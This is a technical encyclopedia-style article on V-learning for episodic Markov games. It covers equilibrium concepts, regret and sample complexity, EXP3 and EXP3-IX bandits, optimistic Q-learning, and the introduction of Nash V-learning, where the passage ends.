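# V-learning: adversarial bandit policy updates with optimistic values in episodic Markov games

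## Markov games, equilibria and regret

V-learning is a family of algorithms for learning to play games that move between states over several steps. For each state and step, a player keeps a single estimate of the total reward still to come and runs a separate adversarial bandit algorithm to choose its actions. Such an algorithm repeatedly picks from a fixed list of actions and learns only the loss of the action it took, while the losses may change arbitrarily between rounds. In V-learning, the loss combines the reward just received with an optimistic estimate of the next state's value, which includes a bonus so that, with high probability, it is at least as high as the value it estimates. Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu introduced the method in 2020 for two opposed players, and *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) generalized it to any number of players. In this version, players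 train without seeing one another's actions, and the number of rounds they need does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

### The game and its values

Lloyd Shapley defined this model in 1953 as a stochastic game, but the learning literature mostly calls it a Markov game. It has $m$ players, $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode. Each episode starts in a fixed state $s_1$. At step $h$, all players see the current state $s$ and choose actions simultaneously, with player $i$ choosing from $A_i$ actions. The state and the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ determine each player's reward $r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})$, which is between 0 and 1, and the probability $P_h(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ of each next state $s'$. We write $K$ for the number of episodes and $A$ for the largest $A_i$.

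The players' rewards can be related in any way. If two players' interests are exactly opposed, the game is zero-sum. Otherwise it is general-sum, which covers anything from teamwork to partial conflict. To keep rewards between 0 and 1, the second player of a zero-sum game usually receives $1 - r_{1,h}$ instead of $-r_{1,h}$, which does not change the equilibria. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov game with one state and one step is a matrix game, such as rock-paper-scissors.

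A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current step and state, and assigns a probability $\pi_{i,h}(a \mid s)$ to each action. A history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier events in the episode. A joint policy $\pi$ specifies how all players act. It is a product policy if the players randomise independently, and a correlated policy if they act on a common random signal.

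The value $V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that player $i$ expects from state $s$ at step $h$ to the end of the episode when everyone follows $\pi$. The Q value $Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the same expectation with the joint action at step $h$ set to $\mathbf{a}$. For Markov policies the Bellman equations link them:

$$Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\, V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s'), \qquad V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi_h(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

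No reward follows the last step, so $V_{i,H+1}^{\pi} = 0$, and one can compute every value by working backwards from the end of the game. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this procedure by its usual name, value iteration, in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

A two-step zero-sum game shows the calculation. At step 2 the game is in state $x$ or state $y$. In $x$ the players play matching pennies: each picks heads or tails, and player 1 earns 1 if the picks agree and 0 if they differ. Each player's best strategy is to pick at random, so $x$ is worth 1/2 to player 1. In $y$ player 1 always earns 0, so $y$ is worth 0. At step 1 player 1 chooses Up or Down while player 2 chooses Left or Right.

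| Joint action at step 1 | Player 1's reward now | Next state | Q value for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 1/4 | $x$ or $y$, even odds | 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2 |
| Up, Right | 1 | $y$ | 1 |
| Down, Left | 1 | $y$ | 1 |
| Down, Right | 0 | $y$ | 0 |

The Q values form a matrix game. If player 1 plays Up with probability 2/3, its expected return is 2/3 against either Left or Right. Player 2 can limit player 1 to 2/3 by playing Left with probability 2/3. Since player 2's reward is one minus player 1's, the whole game is worth 2/3 to player 1 and $2 - 2/3 = 4/3$ to player 2. If player 1 used only the immediate rewards, with 1/4 in the first row, it would play Up with probability 4/7 and guarantee itself only 4/7.

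### What counts as an equilibrium

Player $i$'s best response to $\pi_{-i}$, the policies of all other players, is the policy that maximizes its expected total reward. That maximum, starting from state $s_1$, is $V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)$. Player $i$'s gain from deviating from $\pi$ to its best response is $V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1)$.

A product policy is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium if

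$$\max_{i} \left( V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1) \right) \le \varepsilon,$$

and an exact one if $\varepsilon = 0$. The left-hand side is the equilibrium gap. Suppose that both players in the two-step game choose evenly at random everywhere. Player 1 then expects the average of the four Q values, 5/8. Switching to Up for good would bring it 3/4, and player 2 could push it down to 1/2 by always playing Right. Each gains 1/8 by deviating, so the even mixture is a 1/8-approximate Nash equilibrium.

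A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) satisfies the same inequality, but $\pi$ may be any joint policy, correlated or not. The deviating player must commit in advance to a policy that does not use the common signal, while the other players continue to follow the signal.

Correlated equilibrium (CE) is a stricter test. Think of the signal as telling each player which action to take. A strategy modification $\phi_i$ is a rule by which player $i$, having seen the history and the action it is told to play, may substitute another. Writing $\phi_i \diamond \pi$ for the joint policy in which only player $i$ applies the rule, $\pi$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CE if

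$$\max_{i}\, \max_{\phi_i} \left( V_{i,1}^{\phi_i \diamond \pi}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1) \right) \le \varepsilon.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE. Jin and colleagues give a short proof for Markov games. Under a product policy, the action a player is told to play carries no information about what the others will do, so a modification rule can gain no more than an independent policy could. A Nash equilibrium is therefore a CE. A modification rule may also ignore the instruction, which amounts to playing an independent policy, so a CE must withstand every deviation that a CCE must, along with others.

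Both inclusions are strict, as a matrix game with three actions per player shows. Both players have the same reward matrix, with each player's own action in the rows.

| | other plays A | other plays B | other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose the players use a shared coin flip to decide whether both play A or both play B. Neither gains by deviating, so this is a CE, and each earns 1. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices are not independent. If they toss separate coins instead, they are at a Nash equilibrium but earn only 1/2 each on average. Now suppose a shared draw picks A, B or C with equal probability, and both players play the action drawn. Following the draw earns 5/6 on average, while always playing A or always playing B earns 7/12 and always playing C earns 1/6, so the draw is a CCE.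 It is not a CE, because a player told to play C earns 1/2 by complying and 3/4 by switching to A. This is a weakness of the CCE as a standard of good play, since a CCE can prescribe C a third of the time even though C earns less than an even mixture of A and B whatever the other player does.

The choice of which deviations these definitions allow matters more in Markov games than in matrix games. If the others follow a fixed Markov policy, the player's environment does not change from episode to episode and, as Mao and Başar note in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021), some Markov policy is a best response. But learning algorithms tend to produce a mixture of many past policies, and a player can sometimes do better against a mixture by using memory. Suppose a player plays matching pennies twice, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, against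 an opponent who tosses a coin before the episode and then plays heads both times or tails both times. Any Markov policy has an expected total of 1, while a player that remembers the first outcome always wins the second step and has an expected total of 3/2. Jin and colleagues therefore let the deviating player use any history-dependent policy. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 monograph, restrict the definitions to Markov policies, which is a weaker test when the others play a mixture.

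### Which equilibria an algorithm can compute

The calculation in the example works for any two-player zero-sum Markov game. Starting from the last step, one solves a matrix game at each state and uses its value to compute the payoffs one step earlier. Each matrix game can be solved in polynomial time as a linear program. All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum Markov game have the same value, so one can speak of the value of the game.

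General-sum games have no such method, even for a single matrix game. John Nash proved in 1950 that an equilibrium always exists, but his proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no efficient way to find one. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players. PPAD is the class of search problems in which a solution must exist because, in a directed graph where every node has at most one edge in and one edge out, a path that starts somewhere must also end somewhere. The graph may be exponentially large, so following the path may take exponential time. "Complete" means that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in PPAD, and complexity theorists widely believe that no such algorithm exists.

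The same three authors showed that finding an approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when the permitted error is $n^{-c}$, for $n$ actions and any constant $c > 0$. If the error is a constant $\varepsilon$, an older algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta runs in time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Some three-player games with rational payoffs have only irrational equilibria, so an exact equilibrium cannot always be written with fractions. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that exact computation with three players is complete for FIXP, a class related to PPAD that covers exact fixed points.

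The evidence that Nash equilibria are hard to compute is a little weaker than the evidence for NP-complete problems. This is because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes, as Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Still, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing one, so work on general-sum Markov games has mostly turned to the CCE and the CE, which efficient algorithms can find.

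### Regret and sample complexity

An equilibrium gap belongs to one policy. Regret belongs to a whole history of play. External regret is how much more the best single fixed choice would have earned, in hindsight, than the learner did. In a matrix game the fixed choice is an action. In a Markov game it is a policy, so if the players used $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^K$ in the $K$ episodes, player $i$'s external regret is

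$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(K) = \max_{\pi_i'} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_{i,1}^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}^k}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi^k}(s_1) \right),$$

where $\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}^k$ means that player $i$ uses $\pi_i'$ independently while the others play as they did. A learner has "no regret" if this sum grows more slowly than $K$, so that the average per episode tends to zero.

Dividing the sum by $K$ gives the gain from deviating in the definition of a CCE, applied to the joint policy that picks one of the $K$ episodes at random and replays the policies played in it. Every player's average regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ if and only if the uniform mixture of the policies played is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE. This equivalence is central to *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023). Swap regret, the gain a player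 would have made by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with a fixed alternative, plays the corresponding role for the CE.

The equivalence applies only to the mixture, and the policies played in a single episode can be far from equilibrium. Suppose two players of matching pennies cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads. Each wins half the time, and each would have won half the time with either fixed action, so neither has any regret over a full cycle, and the average of the four rounds is an equilibrium. But in every round the loser could have gained 1 by switching, which is the largest equilibrium gap the game allows.

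In matrix games, standard methods such as exponential weights keep each player's regret after $K$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{K}$, whatever the other players do. Applying these methods to a Markov game by treating each policy as a single action is impractical because there are too many policies. With 100 states, 10 steps and 10 actions, one player has $10^{1000}$ deterministic Markov policies. Foster and colleagues add that low external regret against an arbitrary opponent is intractable in Markov games, both in computation and in the number of episodes needed. One weaker measure for a learner that does not control its opponent is Nash-value regret, which is how far the learner falls short of what the game's equilibrium value would have given it.

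A third measure, sample complexity, is the number of episodes an algorithm needs before it can return a policy whose error, here its equilibrium gap, is at most $\varepsilon$. It does not count rewards lost during those episodes. With one player, a regret bound can be converted into a sample complexity bound, as Chen and colleagues explain in full. If the algorithm runs for $K$ episodes and returns one of the $K$ policies at random, the expected error of that policy is the regret divided by $K$.

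Suppose the regret is $20\sqrt{K}$. After 10,000 episodes it is 2,000, and the returned policy falls short of the optimum by 0.2 on average. After 40,000 episodes the regret has doubled to 4,000, but the average error has halved to 0.1. In general the error is $20/\sqrt{K}$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $400/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many episodes, and an error of 0.01 requires four million. By the same calculation, a regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ gives a sample complexity of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$.

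There is no equally simple conversion in the other direction. An algorithm may try bad actions for thousands of episodes to learn what they do and still return an excellent policy at the end, so its sample complexity can be low although its regret is high.

### The curse of multiagents

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, which is called the curse of multiagents. In an example from Jin and colleagues, ten players with ten actions each have $10^{10}$ joint actions, and an eleventh such player would multiply that number by ten.

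The number of joint actions directly affects any algorithm that keeps Q values. In a single-player problem, a table of Q values is natural to learn because it has one entry per state, step and action, and the best action is the one with the largest entry. In a Markov game, the reward and next state depend on every player's action, so the table needs an entry for each joint action, or $HS\prod_i A_i$ in all. With 10 steps, 100 states and $10^{10}$ joint actions, each player's table has $10^{13}$ entries and takes up about 80 terabytes at eight bytes an entry. Trying every joint action once in a single state would take almost four months at a thousand visits to that state per second. Learning the transition probabilities first and then solving the estimated game does not avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues report a sample complexity of order $SH^4 \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ for that approach,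 even when the learner can sample any state and joint action.

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) cites a lower bound showing that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium in general-sum games must grow exponentially with the number of players. No such bound applies to the CCE. Computing a Nash equilibrium in these games is also PPAD-hard.

A table of state values is not indexed by actions, so it has only $HS$ entries, which is 1,000 in the example, and does not grow when an eleventh player joins. Each visit to a state supplies one sample of the reward and the next state under the joint action that was played, and the estimate averages these samples without recording the other players' actions. A policy for the player's own ten actions adds another 10,000 entries. State values do not rank actions, so a player that keeps only state values needs some other rule for choosing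 among its ten actions, and that rule has to work while the nine other players are changing their policies.

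## Exponential weights and optimistic Q-learning before they were combined (1995 to 2018)

Research on adversarial bandits supplies such a rule. In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$, an adversary sets a loss $\ell_t(a)$ between 0 and 1 for each of $A$ actions $a$. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) introduced the problem, using the example of a sender that repeatedly chooses a route for data packets through a network whose costs follow no fixed distribution.

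The learner has to randomise, because an adversary that can predict its choice in each round can put a loss of 1 on that action and 0 on all the others. The learner then loses $T$ over $T$ rounds, while the best fixed action loses at most $T/A$.

### Exponential weights with one observed loss

The algorithm from 1995 is called EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Later authors simplified it, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the simplified form. In round $t$ the learner draws its action $a_t$ from

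$$p_t(a) = \frac{\exp\left(-\eta \hat L_{t-1}(a)\right)}{\sum_{b} \exp\left(-\eta \hat L_{t-1}(b)\right)}, \qquad \hat L_{t-1}(a) = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \hat\ell_s(a),$$

where $\eta > 0$ is the learning rate and $\hat\ell_s(a)$ is an estimate of the loss of action $a$ in round $s$:

$$\hat\ell_s(a) = \frac{\ell_s(a)}{p_s(a)} \ \text{ if } a = a_s, \qquad \hat\ell_s(a) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The same $p_t$ minimises $\sum_a p(a) \hat L_{t-1}(a) + \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$ over all distributions $p$. The first term favours actions with a low estimated loss, and the second, the negative entropy, penalises concentrating probability on a few actions. Methods that minimise past loss plus a penalty of this kind are called "follow the regularised leader" (FTRL), so EXP3 is FTRL with an entropy penalty and estimated losses.

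Dividing by the probability corrects for how often the learner plays each action. Suppose two actions both have a loss of 0.5 in every round, and the learner plays the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If it added up the observed losses without dividing, the first action's total would grow by 0.45 a round on average and the second's by 0.05, so the second would wrongly appear to have one-ninth the loss. With the division, the second action's estimate is 5 in one round out of ten and 0 in the other nine, which averages to 0.5. In general, the expected estimate is $p_t(a) \cdot \ell_t(a)/p_t(a) = \ell_t(a)$, so the estimate is unbiased for every action.

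The regret bound follows from tracking the total weight $W_t = \sum_a \exp(-\eta \hat L_t(a))$, which starts at $W_0 = A$. Since $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$,

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_a p_t(a)\, e^{-\eta \hat\ell_t(a)} \le 1 - \eta \sum_a p_t(a) \hat\ell_t(a) + \frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_a p_t(a) \hat\ell_t(a)^2.$$

Taking logarithms with $\ln(1+x) \le x$ and adding up the rounds gives an upper bound on $\ln(W_T/A)$. For a lower bound, $W_T$ is at least the weight of any single action $a^\star$, so $\ln W_T \ge -\eta \hat L_T(a^\star)$. Together,

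$$\sum_{t=1}^T \sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a) - \hat L_T(a^\star) \le \frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_a p_t(a) \hat\ell_t(a)^2.$$

The inner sum on the left equals $\ell_t(a_t)$, the learner's loss in round $t$. On the right, the expectation of $p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)^2$ is $p_t(a)^2 \cdot \ell_t(a)^2 / p_t(a)^2 = \ell_t(a)^2 \le 1$, because the estimate is nonzero only when the learner picks $a$, which happens with probability $p_t(a)$. The expected regret is therefore at most $\frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \frac{\eta A T}{2}$, which equals $\sqrt{2AT\ln A}$ when $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln A/(AT)}$.

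With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 679, or 0.07 per round. A learner that saw the losses of all ten actions after each round could have a bound smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{A}$, here about 3.2. The 1995 paper had a weaker rate of order $T^{2/3}$, because its proof shrank the loss estimates to fit between 0 and 1 and then applied a bound for learners that see every action's loss. The journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), improved the rate to order $\sqrt{AT \ln A}$ and proved that, once $T \ge A$, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below $\sqrt{AT}/20$. EXP3 is therefore optimal up to a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln A}$.

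### A small constant in the denominator

The bound holds on average over the learner's random choices, but a single run can be much worse. An action with probability 0.001 and a loss of 1 produces an estimate of 1,000 when the learner picks it. Auer and colleagues estimated that such fluctuations could raise the regret to order $T^{3/4}$, which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$. Their fix, EXP3.P, adds a confidence term to every estimate and mixes a little uniform play into $p_t$. The uniform play keeps adding to the regret even after the learner has found out which actions are bad.

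Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that the uniform play is unnecessary. His algorithm, EXP3-IX, changes EXP3 only in the denominator of the estimate:

$$\tilde\ell_t(a) = \frac{\ell_t(a)}{p_t(a) + \gamma} \ \text{ if } a = a_t, \qquad \tilde\ell_t(a) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, the estimate of 1,000 becomes 91. The estimate is now biased, because its expected value is $\ell_t(a)\, p_t(a)/(p_t(a)+\gamma)$, which is below the true loss, and far below it for actions the learner rarely plays. The learner therefore plays these actions slightly more often. This is why the technique is called "implicit exploration", a name Kocák, Neu and colleagues had used for it in a related problem in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*.

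Neu's proof that the estimates rarely run too high takes only a few steps. Elementary inequalities give $\tilde\ell_t(a) \le \frac{1}{2\gamma} \ln(1 + 2\gamma \hat\ell_t(a))$, where $\hat\ell_t(a)$ is the unbiased estimate. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{2\gamma \tilde\ell_t(a)}\right] \le 1 + 2\gamma \ell_t(a) \le e^{2\gamma \ell_t(a)},$$

given everything that happened before round $t$. It follows that $\exp\left(2\gamma \sum_t (\tilde\ell_t(a) - \ell_t(a))\right)$ has an expectation of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the sum in the exponent exceeds $x$ with probability at most $e^{-2\gamma x}$. Setting this probability to $\delta/A$ and allowing for all $A$ actions shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no action's total estimate exceeds its true total loss by more than $\ln(A/\delta)/(2\gamma)$.

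With $\eta = 2\gamma = \sqrt{2 \ln A/(AT)}$, the regret is then at most

$$2\sqrt{2AT\ln A} + \left(\sqrt{\frac{2AT}{\ln A}} + 1\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. V-learning needs a guarantee of this kind. Its analysis requires the bounds of all $HS$ bandits to hold together. If each bound may fail with probability $\delta/(HS)$, all of them hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the extra cost is only logarithmic. Neu also gave a version whose parameters shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and do not depend on $T$. This matters in a Markov game, where nobody knows in advance how often play will reach a given state.

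### From low regret to equilibrium in one-shot games

When several players repeat a matrix game, each player's loss for an action depends on what the others play. Each player therefore faces an adversarial bandit, and the regret bound holds whatever the others do. If all players run EXP3-IX, they all have low regret, and by the equivalence between regret and CCE the average of their joint play approaches a CCE.

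The number of players hardly affects the time this takes. If the ten players with ten actions each repeat a single matrix game, Neu's bound with $\delta = 0.005$ for each player shows that, after 100,000 rounds, every player's average regret is below 0.1 with probability at least 95%. The empirical distribution of their joint actions is then a 0.1-approximate CCE, although they have tried at most 100,000 of the game's 10 billion joint actions.

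In a two-player zero-sum game the result is stronger, because the players' averages form an approximate Nash equilibrium without any common signal. Let $M$ be the matrix of the row player's losses, which are the column player's gains. In round $t$ the players use mixed strategies $p_t$ and $q_t$, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ over $T$ rounds. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be their average regrets, and let $L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t^\top M q_t$ be the row player's average loss. The definition of regret gives one inequality for each player:

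$$L \le \min_p\, p^\top M \bar q + \varepsilon_1, \qquad L \ge \max_q\, \bar p^\top M q - \varepsilon_2.$$

Combining them,

$$\max_q\, \bar p^\top M q \;\le\; \min_p\, p^\top M \bar q + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

The loss $\bar p^\top M \bar q$ is at most the maximum on the left and at least the minimum on the right. So if both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ by deviating, and $(\bar p, \bar q)$ is an $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$-approximate Nash equilibrium.

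The same inequality proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. Its left side is at least $\min_p \max_q p^\top M q$, and the minimum on the right is at most $\max_q \min_p p^\top M q$. As the regrets go to zero, this shows that the first quantity is at most the second. It is also always at least the second, so the two are equal. Freund and Schapire (1996) proved the theorem by a similar argument in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, and also gave a method for solving games approximately.

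Low regret also helps a player whose opponent does not have it. The first inequality holds against any opponent, and its right-hand side is at most the value of the game plus $\varepsilon_1$. The player therefore does about as well as at equilibrium, or better if the opponent plays badly. The 1995 paper by Auer and colleagues applied this to a player that does not know the matrix. Its strategy approached the value much faster than two earlier strategies for that problem, which were extremely slow.

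### Optimistic Q-learning

The other part of V-learning comes from work on Markov decision processes with fixed rewards and transition probabilities. Let $V^\star_h(s)$ be the largest expected total reward that any policy can collect from state $s$ at step $h$ onward, and let $Q^\star_h(s,a)$ be the same quantity when the first action is $a$. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps an estimate $Q_h(s,a)$ for each state, action and step. After each move, it shifts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. It never estimates the transition probabilities, so it stores $HSA$ entries instead of $HS^2A$.

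The way an agent explores can exponentially change the number of episodes it needs to learn. A common method usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, recall an example like a combination lock where this method fails. At each step in the first half of the episode, one action keeps the agent in a special state, and every other action sends it to states that never give a reward. The agent receives a reward only at the end, and only if it has stayed in the special state. If all estimates start at zero, they remain at zero until the agent happens to take the right action at every one of those steps. With ten actions and 20 steps, random play does this once in $10^{10}$ episodes on average.

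Their algorithm sets every estimate to $H$, the largest possible total, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it updates

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\, Q_h(s,a) + \alpha_t \left[ r + V_{h+1}(s') + b_t \right], \qquad V_h(s) \leftarrow \min\left\{H,\, \max_{a'} Q_h(s,a')\right\},$$

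with the learning rate and the bonus

$$\alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}, \qquad b_t = c\sqrt{\frac{H^3 \iota}{t}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ a logarithmic factor. With high probability, the bonus keeps $Q_h(s,a) \ge Q^\star_h(s,a)$ at all times. An action with a high estimate is then either good, or it disappoints and its estimate falls. In the combination lock, the untried actions keep their high estimates until the agent has tried them, so it works its way through the lock systematically.

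Unrolling the update shows what the estimate consists of. After $t$ visits it is a weighted average of the $t$ targets in the square brackets, in which visit $i$ has the weight

$$\alpha_t^i = \alpha_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} (1-\alpha_j).$$

These weights add up to 1, and the initial value $H$ drops out at the first visit because $\alpha_1 = 1$. For $H = 2$, the learning rates of the first three visits are 1, 3/4 and 3/5. After three visits, the third has weight 0.6, the second $3/4 \cdot 2/5 = 0.3$, and the first $1 \cdot 1/4 \cdot 2/5 = 0.1$. A fourth visit would have weight 0.5 and halve the other three weights.

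Recent visits should get more weight because the agent computed $V_{h+1}(s')$ from its estimates at the time of each visit, and the early estimates were crude. A learning rate of $1/t$ would weight all visits equally, including the early ones. A rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ would base the estimate on so few visits that random variation would dominate it. For $H = 10$, the latest 100 of 1,000 visits carry 10% of the weight under $1/t$, 96% under $1/\sqrt{t}$ and 68% under $\alpha_t$.

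The bonus has to cover the noise in this average. The squared weights sum to at most $2H/t$, so the average is no noisier than a plain average over $t/(2H)$ visits. Next-state values range up to $H$, so the noise is of order $H\sqrt{H/t}$, the same order as the bonus. Optimism then follows by induction backwards from the last step. If the estimates $V_{h+1}$ are at least the true values, the average of the targets can fall below $Q^\star_h$ only through noise, which the bonus offsets.

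### Why errors do not compound

Optimism alone does not make the estimates accurate, since an estimate of $H$ everywhere is optimistic too. The remaining danger is that an error at the last step feeds into the estimates one step earlier, then into those before them, and grows each time. How much it can grow depends on how often the agent reuses one faulty value. Suppose the value at step $h+1$ was too high by some amount when the agent made its $i$-th visit to a state and action at step $h$. That error enters the average after visit $i$ with weight $\alpha_i^i$, the next average with weight $\alpha_{i+1}^i$, and so on. Jin and colleagues show that, for every $i$,

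$$\sum_{t=i}^{\infty} \alpha_t^i = 1 + \frac{1}{H}.$$

For $H = 2$, the first visit has weights 1, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, which add up to 1.5. The total error over all episodes therefore grows by a factor of at most $1 + 1/H$ with each step backward through the episode, and by at most $(1+1/H)^H < e \approx 2.72$ over the whole episode.

Under the rate $1/t$, the first visit's weight falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on as visits accumulate. The sum of these weights grows without limit and is about 7.5 after 1,000 visits. If errors were multiplied by that sum at each of ten steps, they would grow more than 500-million-fold, compared with at most 2.6-fold under $\alpha_t$. Earlier analyses of Q-learning gave sample bounds exponential in $H$.

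The last part of the proof adds up the bonuses. At each step, their total is largest when the agent spreads its $K$ visits evenly over the $SA$ state-action pairs, which makes it of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ up to logarithmic factors. Over $H$ steps this gives a regret of order $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

A more careful bonus saves a factor of $H$. It uses the observed variance of the next-state values in place of their full range. These variances add up to order $H^2$ over an episode, whereas bounding each one by the squared range would give $H^3$. The sample complexity is then of order $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$, one factor of $H$ above the lower bound, although the regret bound has an additional term that dominates when there are few episodes. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still describe as open the question of whether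 any method without a transition model can be optimal in all regimes while keeping its small memory.

### Why neither part is enough alone

Q-learning extends to games if its table has an entry for every joint action. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, analysed such an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games where the players have $A$ and $B$ actions. The algorithm needs on the order of $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while the best lower bound grows only with $A+B$. With 100 actions each, $AB$ is 10,000 and $A+B$ is 200.

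A player could avoid the large table by running Q-learning over its own actions and treating the other players as part of the environment. But the averages and bonuses above rely on rewards and transitions that do not change, and here they change whenever another player changes its policy. Q-learning also always takes the action with the highest estimate, so an opponent that knows the estimates can predict that action and, in matching pennies, could win every round.

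EXP3 handles changing losses and cannot be predicted in this way, but it chooses from a list of actions and does not account for state. Treating each policy as an arm would not solve this, because there are exponentially many policies and EXP3's regret grows with the square root of the number of arms. EXP4, a variant by Auer and colleagues, has regret of order only $\sqrt{AT\ln N}$ against $N$ strategies, but it still stores one weight per strategy. It also covers only problems with a single choice per round, whereas a policy in a Markov game makes $H$ choices whose effects build on one another.

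A more economical design puts a small bandit at each state and step. This works for a single agent when an adversary changes the rewards from episode to episode but the transition probabilities stay fixed. Let $\pi^k$ be the agent's policy in episode $k$, $Q^k_h$ its Q values under that episode's rewards, and $q_h^\star(s)$ the probability that a comparison policy $\pi^\star$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$. The shortfall of $\pi^k$ in episode $k$ is exactly

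$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_s q_h^\star(s) \sum_a \left( \pi^\star_h(a \mid s) - \pi^k_h(a \mid s) \right) Q^k_h(s,a).$$

The innermost sum is the regret of one small bandit in one round, with the Q values as payoffs. The factors $q_h^\star(s)$ are fixed because the transitions never change, so low regret at every state and step adds up to low regret overall. Methods that update the policy at each state in this way are called policy optimisation.

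Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour gave the first such method in 2009, for known transitions. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) gives the newest bounds. Its method applies exponential weights at every state and adds a bonus proportional to the variance of the payoffs across actions.

When the agent must learn the transitions but sees the whole reward function after each episode, these local-policy methods have regret of order $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$, where $S$ counts the states at each step. This is a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ above the lower bound and the same order as optimistic Q-learning with fixed rewards. When the agent knows the transitions but sees only the rewards along its path, their regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. In this setting, an older method that optimises over visit probabilities has regret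 lower by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

In a Markov game the opponent's actions also affect which state comes next, so the factors $q_h^\star(s)$ differ from episode to episode, and low regret at each state no longer guarantees low overall regret. Bai and colleagues point out that a decision process with adversarial transitions is computationally hard even for a learner that sees everything after each episode. They therefore combine bandits and optimistic values to find an equilibrium in self-play, where the algorithm's designer controls both players.

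## Nash V-learning: the first combination, for two opposed players (2020)

Bai and colleagues named this combination Nash V-learning. It applies to two-player zero-sum Markov games, so the notation needs only one reward $r_h(s,a,b)$, which player 1 tries to maximize and player 2 tries to minimize. In this section, player 1 has $A$ actions and player 2 has $B$. Each player runs its own copy of the algorithm, and neither copy uses the other player's actions in its updates.

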